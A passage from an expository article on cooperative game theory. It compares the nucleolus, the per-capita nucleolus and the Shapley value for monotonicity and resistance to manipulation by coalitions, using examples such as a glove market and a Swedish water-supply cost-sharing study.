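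Players 2 and 4 each lose 1, although they belong to both coalitions that improved. Players 1, 2, 4 and 5 together gain 3, so players 1 and 5 could compensate players 2 and 4, but the resulting division would be outside the core. Under the Shapley value, each of these four players receives 0.35 more, and player 3 receives 0.40 less.

Housman and Clark (1998) extended the result to four players in *Core and monotonic allocation methods*. For three players, they found infinitely many core rules that are coalitionally monotonic.

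A glove market is enough to prove the four-player case. Players 1 and 2 each own a left-hand glove, players 3 and 4 each own a right-hand glove, and a pair is worth 12, so the grand coalition is worth 24. Suppose players 2, 3 and 4 find a way to earn 24 without player 1. Player 1 must then get 0 in the core. Since {1,3} and {1,4} are still worth 12 each, players 3 and 4 must get 12 each, which leaves nothing for player 2. Player 2 belongs to the coalition that improved, so a coalitionally monotonic core rule must also have paid player 2 nothing in the original market.

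The same argument applies to each of the other players, with a different group of three improving each time. The rule must therefore have paid everyone nothing, even though there were 24 to divide. Arin (2010) uses this market in *Monotonic core solutions*, and Izquierdo and Rafels apply the argument to a wider family of markets in *Coalitionally Monotonic Set-solutions for Cooperative TU Games*. They also show that the problem remains when a rule selects several core divisions instead of one, so the least core fails too.

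Michael Maschler warned in 1992 that anyone who wants a single division in the core "must face some undesirable non-monotonicity consequences". He advised anyone who considers monotonicity essential, for instance because it provides incentives, not to recommend the nucleolus.

### A cost overrun in southern Sweden

Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1982), in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, found such a failure in a realistic setting. They studied 18 municipalities in the Skåne region that could share a water supply, and combined them into six groups by location and existing pipelines. Group K consists of Kävlinge and Lomma. Supplying all six groups together would cost 83.82 million kronor, compared with 108.61 million if each group supplied itself.

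They then supposed that the joint project cost 4 million more than planned, while the cost of every alternative stayed the same. Group K's charge changes as follows:

| Rule | Charge to K before (million kronor) | Charge to K after (million kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 6.61 | 7.29 |
| Nucleolus | 5.00 | 4.51 |
| Per-capita nucleolus | 3.94 | 4.61 |
| Separable costs–remaining benefits | 5.62 | 5.46 |

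Under the nucleolus, K pays 0.49 million less because the project became more expensive, while the other five groups each pay between 0.41 and 1.19 million more. The last method in the table, which American planners used for reservoirs, has the same defect. It charges each user the extra cost of including them, then divides the remaining costs in proportion to the remaining benefits.

The published costs show why K's charge falls. In a cost game, a coalition's satisfaction is what its members would pay on their own minus what they are charged. After the overrun, the least satisfied coalitions fix the charges of groups H and L at 13.25 and 9.80 million, each 1.19 million higher than before. H, K and L could supply themselves for 27.26 million, so a high charge to K would leave them far worse off than on their own. A low charge to K would do the same to the five groups other than K, which could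 supply themselves for 83.00 million. When K is charged 4.51 million, both coalitions overpay by the same amount, about 0.3 million.

The core is empty with this overrun. But K's charge would also fall, to about 4.50 million, if the total cost rose only to 87.02 million, the highest total at which the core is not empty.

The overrun was hypothetical, but overruns are a practical concern because participants usually agree on a rule before they know the final cost. Young and colleagues note that a similar Swedish project was already costing substantially more than predicted. The region divided costs by population. That method is monotonic, but in this case it would charge two of the groups more than they would pay alone.

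### Satisfaction per member

The per-capita nucleolus, which Young and colleagues call the weak nucleolus, divides each coalition's satisfaction by its number of members before ranking the coalitions. It still lies in the core whenever the core is nonempty, and it meets aggregate monotonicity.

Calleja, Llerena and Sudhölter (2020), in *Monotonicity and Weighted Prenucleoli*, explain that if v(N) rises and everyone gets an equal share of the increase, every coalition's satisfaction per member rises by that share. The ranking of the coalitions therefore stays the same, and the best division changes only by the equal increase. Under the ordinary nucleolus, an equal increase would help large coalitions more than small ones, so the rule moves money between players to correct this. Calleja and colleagues show that no other way of weighting coalitions makes the nucleolus split every increase equally.

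Young and colleagues question whether participants with very different stakes should bear equal shares of a cost overrun. They prefer a proportional nucleolus, which divides each coalition's satisfaction by the coalition's worth and shares an overrun in proportion to what each participant saves.

The per-capita nucleolus can also give a null player a negative payoff when the core is empty. If a fourth player who adds nothing joins the running example, that player has to pay the others 0.75.

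The per-capita version also fails coalitional monotonicity, since no core rule can meet it. In Arin's six-player example, any five players including player 1 are worth 4, all six are worth 10, and every other coalition is worth 0. The per-capita nucleolus pays 5 to player 1 and 1 to each of the others. If the worth of {1,2,3,4,5} then rises to 8 and that of the grand coalition to 12, player 1's pay falls to about 4.10, although player 1 belongs to both coalitions. The ordinary nucleolus splits the total equally in both cases, so every player's pay rises.

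### When a loss may be reasonable

Defenders of the nucleolus can reply that a change in the game also changes the players' bargaining positions. A player who contributes as much as before, or more, may receive less if others have become harder to replace.

Another of Arin's examples illustrates this if we think of player 1 as the owner of a workshop and the other three players as workers. The owner and any two workers can produce 4, and the third worker adds nothing. A new method then lets all four produce 8 together, while smaller groups produce the same as before. The three rules give:

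| Rule | Owner before | Owner after | Each worker before | Each worker after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Nucleolus | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Per-capita nucleolus | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

Before the change, the owner could replace any worker with another, so no worker had the power to demand pay. Afterwards, losing any one worker halves the output, so it is not absurd for the owner's share of the total to fall. In *On (non-) monotonicity of cooperative solutions*, Tauman and Zapechelnyuk (2010) use a four-player game to argue that aggregate monotonicity is unappealing in some economic settings.

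But an owner who expects to be paid according to the nucleolus would rather not introduce the new method, even though it doubles output. The defence therefore works better for describing a bargain than for designing a pay scheme. Wang and colleagues propose their rules for dividing revenue within an organisation, where the effect on incentives matters more.

Core membership and monotonicity are compatible in some classes of games, such as convex games, where the Shapley value has both properties. However, Toru Hokari showed in 2000 that the nucleolus can fail aggregate monotonicity even in convex games, if there are four or more players.

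The other main class consists of games that have a non-empty core and in which no coalition can earn anything without a particular player, such as the workshop's owner. *Coalitional games* (2012) introduces a family of monotonic core rules for these games. Arin reports that neither version of the nucleolus is monotonic throughout this class. In the workshop, the only core division before the change pays the owner 4, so a monotonic core rule must pay the owner at least 4 afterward.

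The revenue-sharing game is in neither class. It is not convex, because its Shapley value lies outside the core, and no unit belongs to every productive coalition.

### Coalitions that alter the game

Players can also gain by changing how they account for a coalition's worth. Suppose players 2 and 3 in the running example assign a cost of 6 to player 2 alone and credit their partnership with an extra 6. Player 2 is now worth −6 alone, {1,2} is worth 14 instead of 20, and all the other worths stay the same. Player 1 adds as much to every coalition as before.

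The nucleolus changes from (4, 14, 24) to (2, 12, 28), so players 2 and 3 together gain 2 without producing anything more. Under the Shapley value, player 1 still gets 9, so the change can only move money between players 2 and 3.

Basteck and Huettner call a rule reallocation-proof if no coalition can gain in total from this kind of internal shift, which leaves the coalition's worth and outsiders' contributions unchanged. They prove that, except in two-player games, the Shapley value is the only reallocation-proof rule that is efficient and symmetric, gives nothing to null players, and never lets a coalition gain by lowering its own worth. The nucleolus meets all these conditions except reallocation-proofness.

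They see the two kinds of protection as complementary, because a core rule protects against groups that leave and the Shapley value against groups that stay and misrepresent the game.

The Shapley value protects against manipulation by a coalition unless the coalition can change what outsiders appear to contribute. In Basteck and Huettner's example, a company advertises through search, display and email ads, and the managers of search and email want more credit. If they attribute 12 sales from their joint work to email alone, and the combined figure for email and display also rises by 12, their total Shapley payment stays the same. If they can keep that combined figure unchanged, display appears to add 12 fewer sales to email, and search and email together gain 2 at display's expense. With three or more players, the only efficient and symmetric rule that also prevents this is an equal split,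 which ignores contributions.
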